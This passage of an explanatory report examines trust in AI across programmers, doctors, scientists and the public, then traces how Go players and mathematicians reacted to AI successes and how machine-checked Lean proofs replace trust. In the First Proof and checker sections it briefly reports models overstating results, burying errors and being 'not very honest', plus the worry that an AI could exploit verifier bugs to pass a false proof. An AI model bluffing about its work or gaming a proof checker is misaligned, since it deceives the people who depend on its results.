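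This could account for almost the whole fall. If every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI, then 42 percent of users trusted it and 31 percent distrusted it, nearly the same as in 2024. Some non-users were surely neutral, so users probably did lose some trust, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published tables. The drop in favourable views is uncertain for the same reason. In 2024 that question apparently went only to people who used AI or planned to. If nobody outside that group had a favourable view in 2025, then 71 percent of those in it did, compared with 72 percent the year before.

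Stack Overflow has suggested caution for a different reason, saying that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer. But the 2024 tables already include "neither trust nor distrust", which 27 percent chose.

### Did trust recover in 2026?

In October 2026 Stack Overflow (2026) published a survey with 30,903 responses and reported that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The earlier figure was actually 33 percent, and the two questions are too different to compare. The new question, which 14,304 people answered, asked when they trust AI.

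| When programmers trust AI's output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The first three answers make up most of the 87 percent, and someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI's accuracy in 2025 could truthfully have chosen any of them. The most popular answer hardly describes trust if it means that people verify the output before using it, because they are then relying on their own check. Only 6.6 percent would clearly rely on AI for an important decision.

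The survey therefore cannot show whether trust fell again, levelled off or recovered. The question on favourable views changed less, and its results suggest that opinion stopped falling. The share with a very favourable view rose from 23 to 32 percent, while the share with an unfavourable view rose slightly, from 20 to 22 percent. But Stack Overflow had renamed the milder positive answer from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead.

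The rise in use from 79 to 83 percent is also uncertain. The newer figure, from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), is the share who use at least one AI tool in their work. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the question changed. Earlier surveys asked whether people used AI tools in their development process, while the 2026 survey asked whether they used AI tools or agents at work. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) The 2026 survey also gave people a list to tick, which can remind them of tools they would otherwise forget to count.

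The respondents are also volunteers. Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users are more likely to take part (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Responses have fallen by more than half since 2024, when there were about 65,000. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that many people now visit the site less for simple questions. Programmers who are happy to ask a chatbot may have stopped visiting and taking the survey, which would leave a more sceptical group of respondents.

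Stack Overflow also sells access to its human-written answers, and its chief executive used the 2025 results to argue for a "trusted human intelligence layer". But the company publicised the apparent recovery in 2026 just as eagerly, so its figures are unlikely to be explained by a wish to make AI look bad.

Two other surveys give some support to the finding that many programmers use AI without trusting it much. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers by the team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchain applications, 88 percent used AI tools at least monthly and 45 percent said they distrusted the output. DORA, a research programme on software teams, found in 2024 that only 24 percent trusted AI-generated code "a lot" or "a great deal". Stack Overflow's figure for the same year was higher, at 43 percent, but it included everyone who trusted it "somewhat".

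### Answers that are almost right

The most common complaint in 2025, from 66 percent of programmers, was about AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". Debugging AI-generated code takes more time, 45 percent said. (The company's blog post matches these percentages to the wrong complaints.) Only 4 percent said they had no problems.

Code that is almost right can be worse than code that plainly fails. When a program crashes at once, the programmer knows something is wrong, but one that miscalculates customers' bills only in leap years may pass the obvious tests and cause trouble months later. To find the fault, the programmer has to understand code that a machine wrote.

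A programmer may have good reason to distrust an AI tool that is usually right, because fixing its occasional faults can take more time than the tool saves. Suppose a piece of code takes 30 minutes to write by hand. AI drafts it in one minute and the programmer spends 10 minutes checking it, but one draft in five contains a subtle fault. With AI, the average time is 23 minutes if each fault takes an hour to find and fix, but 35 minutes if each takes two hours, even though the tool is equally accurate in both cases. Programmers can also misjudge how much time AI saves them.

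How hard the output is to check also helps explain which tasks programmers give AI. In 2026, 67 percent of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Ardan Labs points out that programmers can compile and test code, while other work lacks such clear feedback. About 75 percent of respondents found AI useful for implementation, compared with 35 percent for communication.

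Trust in AI differs only slightly with programmers' experience, though experienced programmers are often described as the most distrustful. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025), for example, says the divide grows with experience.

| Experience, 2025 | Uses AI daily | Trusts its accuracy | Distrusts its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 40% | 37% | 44% |
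| 1–5 years of work | 56% | 34% | 43% |
| 5–10 years | 53% | 33% | 46% |
| More than 10 years | 47% | 31% | 47% |

Non-users may again explain the pattern, because experienced programmers are less likely to use AI. If no non-users trusted it, then 40 percent of users did, both among people with one to five years of work and among those with more than ten. Trust varied much more by country. Fifty-six percent of programmers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Germany. Programmers in these countries presumably have access to much the same tools, so their trust must depend partly on something other than the quality of the output.

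### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, has surveyed them about AI three times. Its *AMA Augmented Intelligence Research* (2025) covers the surveys from August 2023 and November 2024, and its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) adds 1,692 doctors surveyed in January and February 2026. "Augmented intelligence" is the association's preferred name for AI.

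| Doctors' answers | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one AI application in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 68% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| More concerned than excited | 29% | 25% | 23% |

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) gives a higher headline figure, with 81 percent of doctors using AI, but that includes 9 percent who were uncertain which AI applications their practice offered. The 66 percent the association originally published for 2024 included 18 percent who were uncertain.

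Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that doctors could skip questions in the 2026 survey, unlike in earlier ones. Of the 1,692 who took part, 1,342 answered the question about using AI, and those who skipped it may have been less interested in AI. Even if none of the doctors who skipped the question used AI, 57 percent of all participants would be users, still well above the 2024 figure.

Much of the growth in doctors' use of AI has been in reading and paperwork. The share who use it to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13 percent in 2024 to 39 percent in 2026, and the share who use it to summarise patients' charts rose from 12 to 28 percent. Use for help with diagnosis rose only from 12 to 17 percent. Doctors can check a draft visit note against their memory of the visit, but a wrong diagnosis may be harder to notice and do more damage. A mistaken summary of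 treatment standards could also harm a patient, though.

Excitement grew much less than use. Doctors are still far more positive than the public. In Pew's 2026 poll, 9 percent of the public were mainly excited about AI and 52 percent were mainly concerned. The AMA and Pew asked almost identical questions, but the AMA asked about AI in doctors' professional lives and Pew asked about AI in daily life. This difference may explain some of the gap, since a doctor who welcomes help with notes could still dislike AI's effects on schools or politics.

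Doctors' biggest worry is privacy, which 41 percent expected AI to harm and 13 percent expected it to help. Seventy percent were also concerned about skill loss among medical students and trainees, but only 28 percent were concerned about losing their own skills. That resembles the public's tendency to expect worse effects on society than on their own lives, but it could also be a fair judgement, because experienced doctors learned their skills before AI could do the work for them. Thirty-five percent of doctors with less than ten years in practice were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21 percent of those with more than thirty years.

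### What doctors say would raise their trust

In 2024, 47 percent of doctors ranked more government oversight of AI-enabled medical devices first among regulations that would increase their trust. In 2026, the top choice was clear rules on who is legally liable when AI causes harm, which 31 percent ranked first. This change may reflect the different options offered rather than a shift in doctors' concerns from safety to lawsuits, because the 2024 list had five options and did not include liability, while the 2026 list had seven. Doctors already cared about liability in 2023, when 87 percent said it was important that they not be liable for an AI model's errors, according to the American Medical Association's *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*.

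Liability rules might increase use without increasing trust, because a doctor who cannot be sued for an AI system's mistake has less to lose by depending on it. Independent testing, by contrast, gives doctors evidence that the tool works. In 2026, 88 percent of doctors surveyed said it was important that a trusted organisation had validated an AI tool's safety and effectiveness and continued to monitor it.

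In 2024, 58 percent of doctors considered it important to understand a model's inputs and outputs, compared with 82 percent who considered validation and monitoring important. Only 46 percent thought it important that other doctors they knew were using the tool, though people may not like to admit how much their colleagues influence them. The Johns Hopkins clinicians thought less of a colleague for using AI, which suggests that professional opinion does matter.

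Whether doctors will accept an AI tool also depends on who provides it. Seventy-one percent were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 percent for tools the institution provided. The difference mostly reflects trust in whoever handles the data, which a more accurate model would not necessarily improve.

These answers describe what doctors believe would persuade them. A majority rated 19 of the 21 conditions on the 2026 list as important, which suggests that any sensible safeguard is easy to agree with. The AMA also campaigns for doctors to have a say in how hospitals adopt AI, so it has an interest in reporting that they want one.

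### Scientists and students

Scientists also became more cautious as they used AI more. Wiley, an academic publisher, surveyed researchers around the world for its *ExplanAItions* reports in 2024 and 2025. The share who used AI rose from 57 to 84 percent, while the share worried about inaccurate or invented answers rose from 51 to 64 percent. In 2024 researchers thought AI already outperformed people on more than half of the tasks Wiley listed, but by 2025 that had fallen to less than a third.

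Researchers rated AI as less capable over that year even though its measured capability rose. Many may have overestimated AI before they tried it on their own work. The drop may also reflect a change in who answered, because Wiley's surveys did not follow the same people over time and respondents chose whether to take part.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. A chemist can value AI as a source of ideas without trusting any of them until an experiment has confirmed it. Mathematicians have an easier way to confirm results, because a computer can check a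 complete proof.

In the programmers' survey, use of AI among people learning to code rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025, while favourable views fell from 72 to 53 percent and trust in its accuracy fell from 49 to 37 percent. Because the 2025 figures include non-users, trust among users could have been as high as 51 percent, so it may not have fallen. Favourable views did fall, even after the same correction, to at most 66 percent among learners who used AI or planned to. Like young American adults in general, these learners seem to have come to view AI less favourably for reasons other than its accuracy.

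British universities saw an even faster rise in use. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, found in its *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* that 88 percent of undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Fear of being accused of cheating discouraged 53 percent from using it, and false or invented answers discouraged 51 percent. Students who avoid AI may therefore worry as much about their teachers' reaction as about the tool.

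### AI researchers and the public

People who build or study AI are much more optimistic about it than the public is. In late 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts mainly through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| Answer in Pew's 2024 surveys | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
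| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| Fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* emphasises the 50-point gap on how people do their jobs, a figure from the same Pew surveys rather than a separate measurement. The gap on the number of jobs was 25 points, and about four in ten experts expected fewer jobs. An engineer could believe both that AI will make the remaining jobs more pleasant and that there will be fewer of them.

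Both groups were pessimistic about AI's effect on elections, and more than half of each worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey conducted in 2023, more than a third of the AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, though most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

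These surveys are two or three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The share of the public expecting fewer jobs has risen to 71 percent, but without a new survey of similar experts, it is unclear whether the gap between experts and the public has widened.

### Why experts and the public disagree

AI researchers may be more hopeful because they know more, though greater knowledge does not seem to produce trust in general. Programmers with ten years of experience trust AI's code no more than beginners do, and scientists lowered their opinion of AI's abilities as more of them used it. Programmers know what good code looks like, while AI researchers know how the models work and how quickly they have improved. AI researchers may be judging what AI will become, and programmers what it produces now. But knowing how models work does not guarantee good forecasts about society.

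AI researchers also have more to gain. Their skills are in demand, and some own shares in AI companies. Doctors could gain too, because AI can take over paperwork that many of them dislike. In 2024, 57 percent called automating administrative burdens AI's biggest opportunity. But self-interest doesn't explain some large differences. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male AI experts but only 36 percent of female ones expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Programmers have a lot to lose, but in 2025, 64 percent did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, compared with 68 percent the year before.

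The surveys of professionals best support a third explanation, that people are judging different tasks. Seventy-eight percent of doctors expected AI to help with efficiency at work, but only 13 percent expected it to help with patient privacy. Such differences within a profession are larger than most of the gaps between professions. When Pew asks about AI's effect on the country, a researcher may think of new medicines while a cashier thinks of self-checkout machines. Naming the subject does not remove the disagreement, though, since experts and the public were still 40 points apart on medical care.

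People who expect AI to do good are also more likely to make a career of it. If that is the main reason for the gap, AI researchers were optimistic before they gained expert knowledge of the technology. Testing this would require surveying students before they choose a field and again several years later.

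## How Go players and mathematicians changed their minds

Programmers can argue for years about how good an AI tool is, partly because a subtle fault in the code it writes may take months to appear. These arguments end sooner in the board game Go, where one side wins, and in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In both fields, AI did things that experts had thought were years away, and well-known people said publicly what they thought of AI before and after.

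### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game has far too many possible continuations for the kind of search Deep Blue used in chess, and strong players often describe choosing moves by feel. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself.

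In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, agreed to play it that March and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. This was reasonable on the evidence he had, because Fan ranked far below him and top professionals had found weak moves in the published games. But AlphaGo had kept improving since those games were played in October 2015, and Lee lost 4–1. After the third defeat he apologised and said he had misjudged what the program could do.

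Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player at the time, changed his mind more than once. After Lee's first loss he wrote that AlphaGo could not beat him. After the third he thought he would probably lose too, but he regained some confidence when Lee won the fourth. Around New Year 2017 a stronger version played 60 fast games online against leading professionals, including Ke, and lost none of them. Ke wrote that after people had spent thousands of years refining their tactics, computers had shown them that they were wrong. He lost his own match against AlphaGo 3–0 in May.

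DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but from late 2017 players could download free programs of similar design, such as Leela Zero and later KataGo. These programs estimate the chance of winning after each possible move, so a professional can go through a finished game and see which moves most changed the odds. Players soon began using openings that their teachers had warned against, such as invading a corner very early.

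*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better moves after AI surpassed them. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became associated with better play.

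A Go program did the scoring, so players who merely copied such programs would score well. That matters less than in most fields, because the programs beat every human player, and agreeing with them more often usually means playing better. The timing alone can't prove that AI training caused the improvement, but decades of earlier data make a coincidence unlikely.

Even a Go program that beats every champion can have weaknesses. Researchers discovered one in KataGo by training another program to look for it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games, slowly encircling a large group of KataGo's stones. Professionals are right to trust KataGo's evaluations of ordinary positions, but its record of wins doesn't justify trusting it in every position.

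Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. He clearly believed in AI's ability, and that was why he no longer enjoyed the game. Other professionals also accepted that AI was stronger, but they made the programs part of their daily training.

### Mathematicians before 2026

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares November's proof to "Move 37", a move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that commentators at first thought might be a mistake. Mathematicians had much more warning than Go players did, and some had expected AI to become useful.

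Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. In 2023 he predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* judges he was right. His reports in the meantime were modest. In September 2024 he compared working with a new OpenAI model to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student. In October 2025 he said ChatGPT had saved him several hours of calculation and programming.

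That same month, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In fact, it had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website that lists which Erdős problems are still open, called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and rivals mocked the company.

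The mockery was fair, and the episode gave mathematicians a reason to distrust what companies say about their models. But GPT-5 had done something useful, because finding a forgotten solution written in different terminology can save a mathematician months.

### First Proof

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a test whose answers no model could find in print. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) describes how the team took ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove a theorem) from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies and anyone else one week to prove them.

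OpenAI's model produced five proofs that appeared correct, and Google DeepMind's produced six, though experts disagreed about one of these. Together, the two models solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially. The best public models had solved only two in the team's own trials, and outsiders who set up groups of models to check each other's work solved one more.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, said the performance was higher than he had expected. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, who was on the team, said they were quite impressed. But Litt also said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models overstated published results or buried a crucial mistake in a long calculation. Litt said that students make errors without trying to, while "the models are not very honest".

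These mathematicians came to believe that AI could do more than they had thought, but that its proofs were hard to believe without checking. The same ten problems justified both views. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, another team member, said one lesson of the round was how hard it can be to check correctness.

### The summer of 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős on a problem that many people had worked on. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for every ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0.

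Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. The counterexample used algebraic number theory, and people who knew that field had no particular reason to work on this problem. A week later, human mathematicians used the same ideas to disprove another well-known conjecture, on sums and products. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University called this the most interesting part. He had also said that AI's attempts at Erdős problems included "complete abject nonsense", but he called this result brilliant.

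Quanta Magazine recorded that discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. It found a counterexample that was hard to find but quick to check, and short enough to fit in a social media post.

In a public lecture on 24 July, Tao said AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett, in *The summer AI ate math*, found the lecture more foreboding than anything Tao had previously said about AI. In a *New Scientist* interview quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, Tao said the field needed to overhaul its culture by the end of the year. He had foreseen roughly what AI would be able to do by 2026, but he seems to have changed his mind about how urgently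 mathematicians had to respond.

Others at the congress were calmer. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said he was "absolutely not alarmed" by AI's results in school competitions. He was more worried that governments would use AI as a pretext for cutting research and teaching.

By August more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union backs. It asks researchers to disclose which tools they use, credit earlier work properly and remain responsible for the correctness of their results. It also warns that private companies could come to dominate research. The signatories did not reject AI, and a mathematician could sign out of either enthusiasm for it or fear of it.

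### The doubters of August

In August, some writers still thought AI's successes had a clear limit. The Decoder reported that the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, were as far beyond AI as they were beyond people. It quoted the mathematician Trefor Bazett, who said AI was not close to replacing human researchers. Schneier on Security argued that AI's successes had come from either finding counterexamples or applying known techniques where nobody had thought to try them, and that AI had not yet built a substantial new theory.

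The limit on hard problems didn't last. Howlett reports that in early September, mathematicians using Anthropic and OpenAI models solved one of the six. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede identify it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. They note that a heated dispute followed over how much of the credit belonged to people. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the six, was solved in November. Few people had expected that, and forecasters had put it years away.

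The argument about new theory is harder to settle. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, described the proof in an announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on an older argument for a simpler version of the problem, and Alpöge had started by combining two ideas, one of them already "new and shocking". He guided the work to the right setting, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Mathematicians will have to work through the proof to judge whether it counts as a new theory or an extraordinary combination of old ones. Schneier on Security had predicted that AI would manage this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later".

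By the end of September, some mathematicians thought the debate about the models' ability had ended. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Reingold (2026) wrote that the community seemed to have moved past denial, and that people no longer said the models were nice but couldn't do real mathematics.

### How a machine-checked proof replaces trust

Whether a machine-checked proof passes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule.

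Formal proof checking removes most of the reason to care whether the AI is honest. A model may be wrong 99 times out of 100, or bluff as Litt described, but a proof that passes the check is still valid. If trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, mathematicians no longer have to trust the AI, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. They still have to trust the checking program and whoever wrote the formal version of the theorem.

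Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. In August 2026 a stranger emailed him to say that the formal proof was finished, and he took the sender for a crank. The email was from Anthropic, whose model had written more than 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

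Buzzard compiled the code (had the computer process it and check for errors), ran a tool that confirms which theorem it proves, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out". He revised his view of how much mathematics AI could put into formal language, and how fast. He learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem, since he was already 99.9 percent sure of Wiles's proof.

Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) later set out what to ask before believing that claim. Nine days later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, applied the same criteria to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to almost all complex numbers s. It states that wherever the function equals zero, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of s is 1/2. If true, it would give the best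 possible control over how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

| What to ask | What could go wrong | How people checked the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | The code states a different theorem | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
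| Does the code compile? | It contains errors or missing pieces | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | It proves something weaker under the same name | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug in the checker lets a false step through | Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it |

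The statement is especially hard to dispute because it predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could change it to fit the proof.

The last check matters more than it used to. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and helped expose several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. People began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he built a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The new checker was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

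Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checking software, not Claude, accepted the proof, and others repeated the checks on their own machines. This addresses the concern that his checks might seem circular because he ran them with Claude Code, an Anthropic product.

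### Does the code say what the paper says?

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which would have exposed the mistake.

Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

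A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, because small slips can change its meaning. Buzzard gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers a, b and c and any power of at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it could pass. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof would pass but show less than people thought.

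For advanced subjects, the comparison can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the proof by Axiom's system was itself the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

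In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think that doing this badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Does the result matter?

Checking a proof by computer doesn't show whether the theorem is worth knowing or what anyone has learned from it. Landymore (2026) complains in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no readable paper came with the code. Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real length was 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

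De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that what Alpöge released is therefore not a proof in the full sense. This is mostly a disagreement about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is still true and mathematicians can now use it. Their stronger point is that people have yet to get much of what they hoped for from a proof, such as an explanation and new methods.

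Critics on social media accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts, which would be another case of the AI effect. Buzzard responds in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), conceding that a few years ago many mathematicians would have said that the biggest prizes go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But William Thurston argued in 1994, long before AI threatened to outdo mathematicians at proving theorems, that the aim of mathematics was human understanding. So this aim is not new, even if mathematicians emphasise it more now that proofs are plentiful.

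Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying. He thinks the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". AI may help with that too, but readers will have to judge whether the explanation is good.

### Accepting the results and objecting to the change

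Much of the strongest opposition to AI comes from people who take its ability seriously. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medallist, said he cried after OpenAI's October release. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said (Thompson, 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, wrote that a version of ChatGPT had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the answers but found the experience "not particularly pleasant". He fears that the literature will keep growing while no community of people understands it.

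Others refuse to use AI at all. Peter Scholze, also a Fields Medallist, said in a public discussion that he would "die on that hill". He pointed to new record-breaking elliptic curves, a kind of equation that number theorists study, that AI had produced without explanation. "We didn't learn anything really," he said. Scholze belongs to the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work. Some joined because they worry about what AI might do to the planet or to humanity, a concern that a better theorem prover would not address. A separate advisory group, which includes three Fields Medallists, asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models.

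Many mathematicians welcome the change. Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. In November, introducing a post by Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, he wrote that in 2024 he would not have believed what mathematicians can now do. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London compared frontier models to "a solid and indefatigable PhD student", a clear step up from the mediocre one Tao had compared them to two years earlier. Litt expects AI tools to help him do the best work of his life.

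András Juhász of the University of Oxford admits that he fears for his job. But he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to add to public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries, and that it would be wrong to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to change the profession's direction rather than make it obsolete, and want departments to hire people more for their understanding and judgement than for their list of papers.

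Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* expresses both excitement and grief. It rejects the mathematician Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve jobs for people who avoid AI. It argues that anyone who cares about applications cannot ignore a discovery just because a machine helped to make it.

In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*, a mathematician describes working on both sides of this divide within a few weeks. One colleague, Saul Freedman, would collaborate only without AI because of its environmental and social effects. Together they solved a problem that two other people had tried and failed to solve with AI. Meanwhile another colleague, Aluna Rizzoli, used an OpenAI model to design a 43-hour search that found an object the writer's team had sought for more than two years. Rizzoli's success gave Freedman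 no reason to drop his objection, which did not depend on AI being bad at mathematics.

### How far a few famous names can stand for a profession

The people who made these statements are a small and unusual group. Journalists seek out Fields Medallists and are more likely to quote those who cry than those who are unmoved. Mathematicians who blog about AI are likely to have strong views on it, and some, such as Alpöge, work for the companies concerned.

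The 3,000 signatures on the Leiden Declaration don't show how many mathematicians agree with it. Gowers, for example, broadly supports it but hasn't signed. Reingold's remark about the end of denial is one observer's impression. Junior mathematicians have the most to lose, but they appear mostly anonymously in accounts by senior mathematicians, such as the postdoctoral researcher who told Buzzard they were thinking of leaving research. Only a survey of randomly chosen mathematicians could show what share of the profession believes AI is capable, uses it or welcomes it.

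For Go, at least, the evidence covers the whole profession. Shin and colleagues analysed moves by professionals of every rank and found that they played better after AI overtook them, but the data do not measure how many, like Lee, enjoyed the game less.

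## Experiments on what raises and lowers trust

Go professionals came to depend on AI after it beat them, but in a well-known set of experiments, people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it beat them. Such experiments can show what causes trust to change, which surveys usually can't, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Most of them concern algorithms, meaning any formula or program that turns data into a forecast or recommendation, and many predate ChatGPT.

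### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They had to predict how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw 15 of the model's predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on the next ten students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

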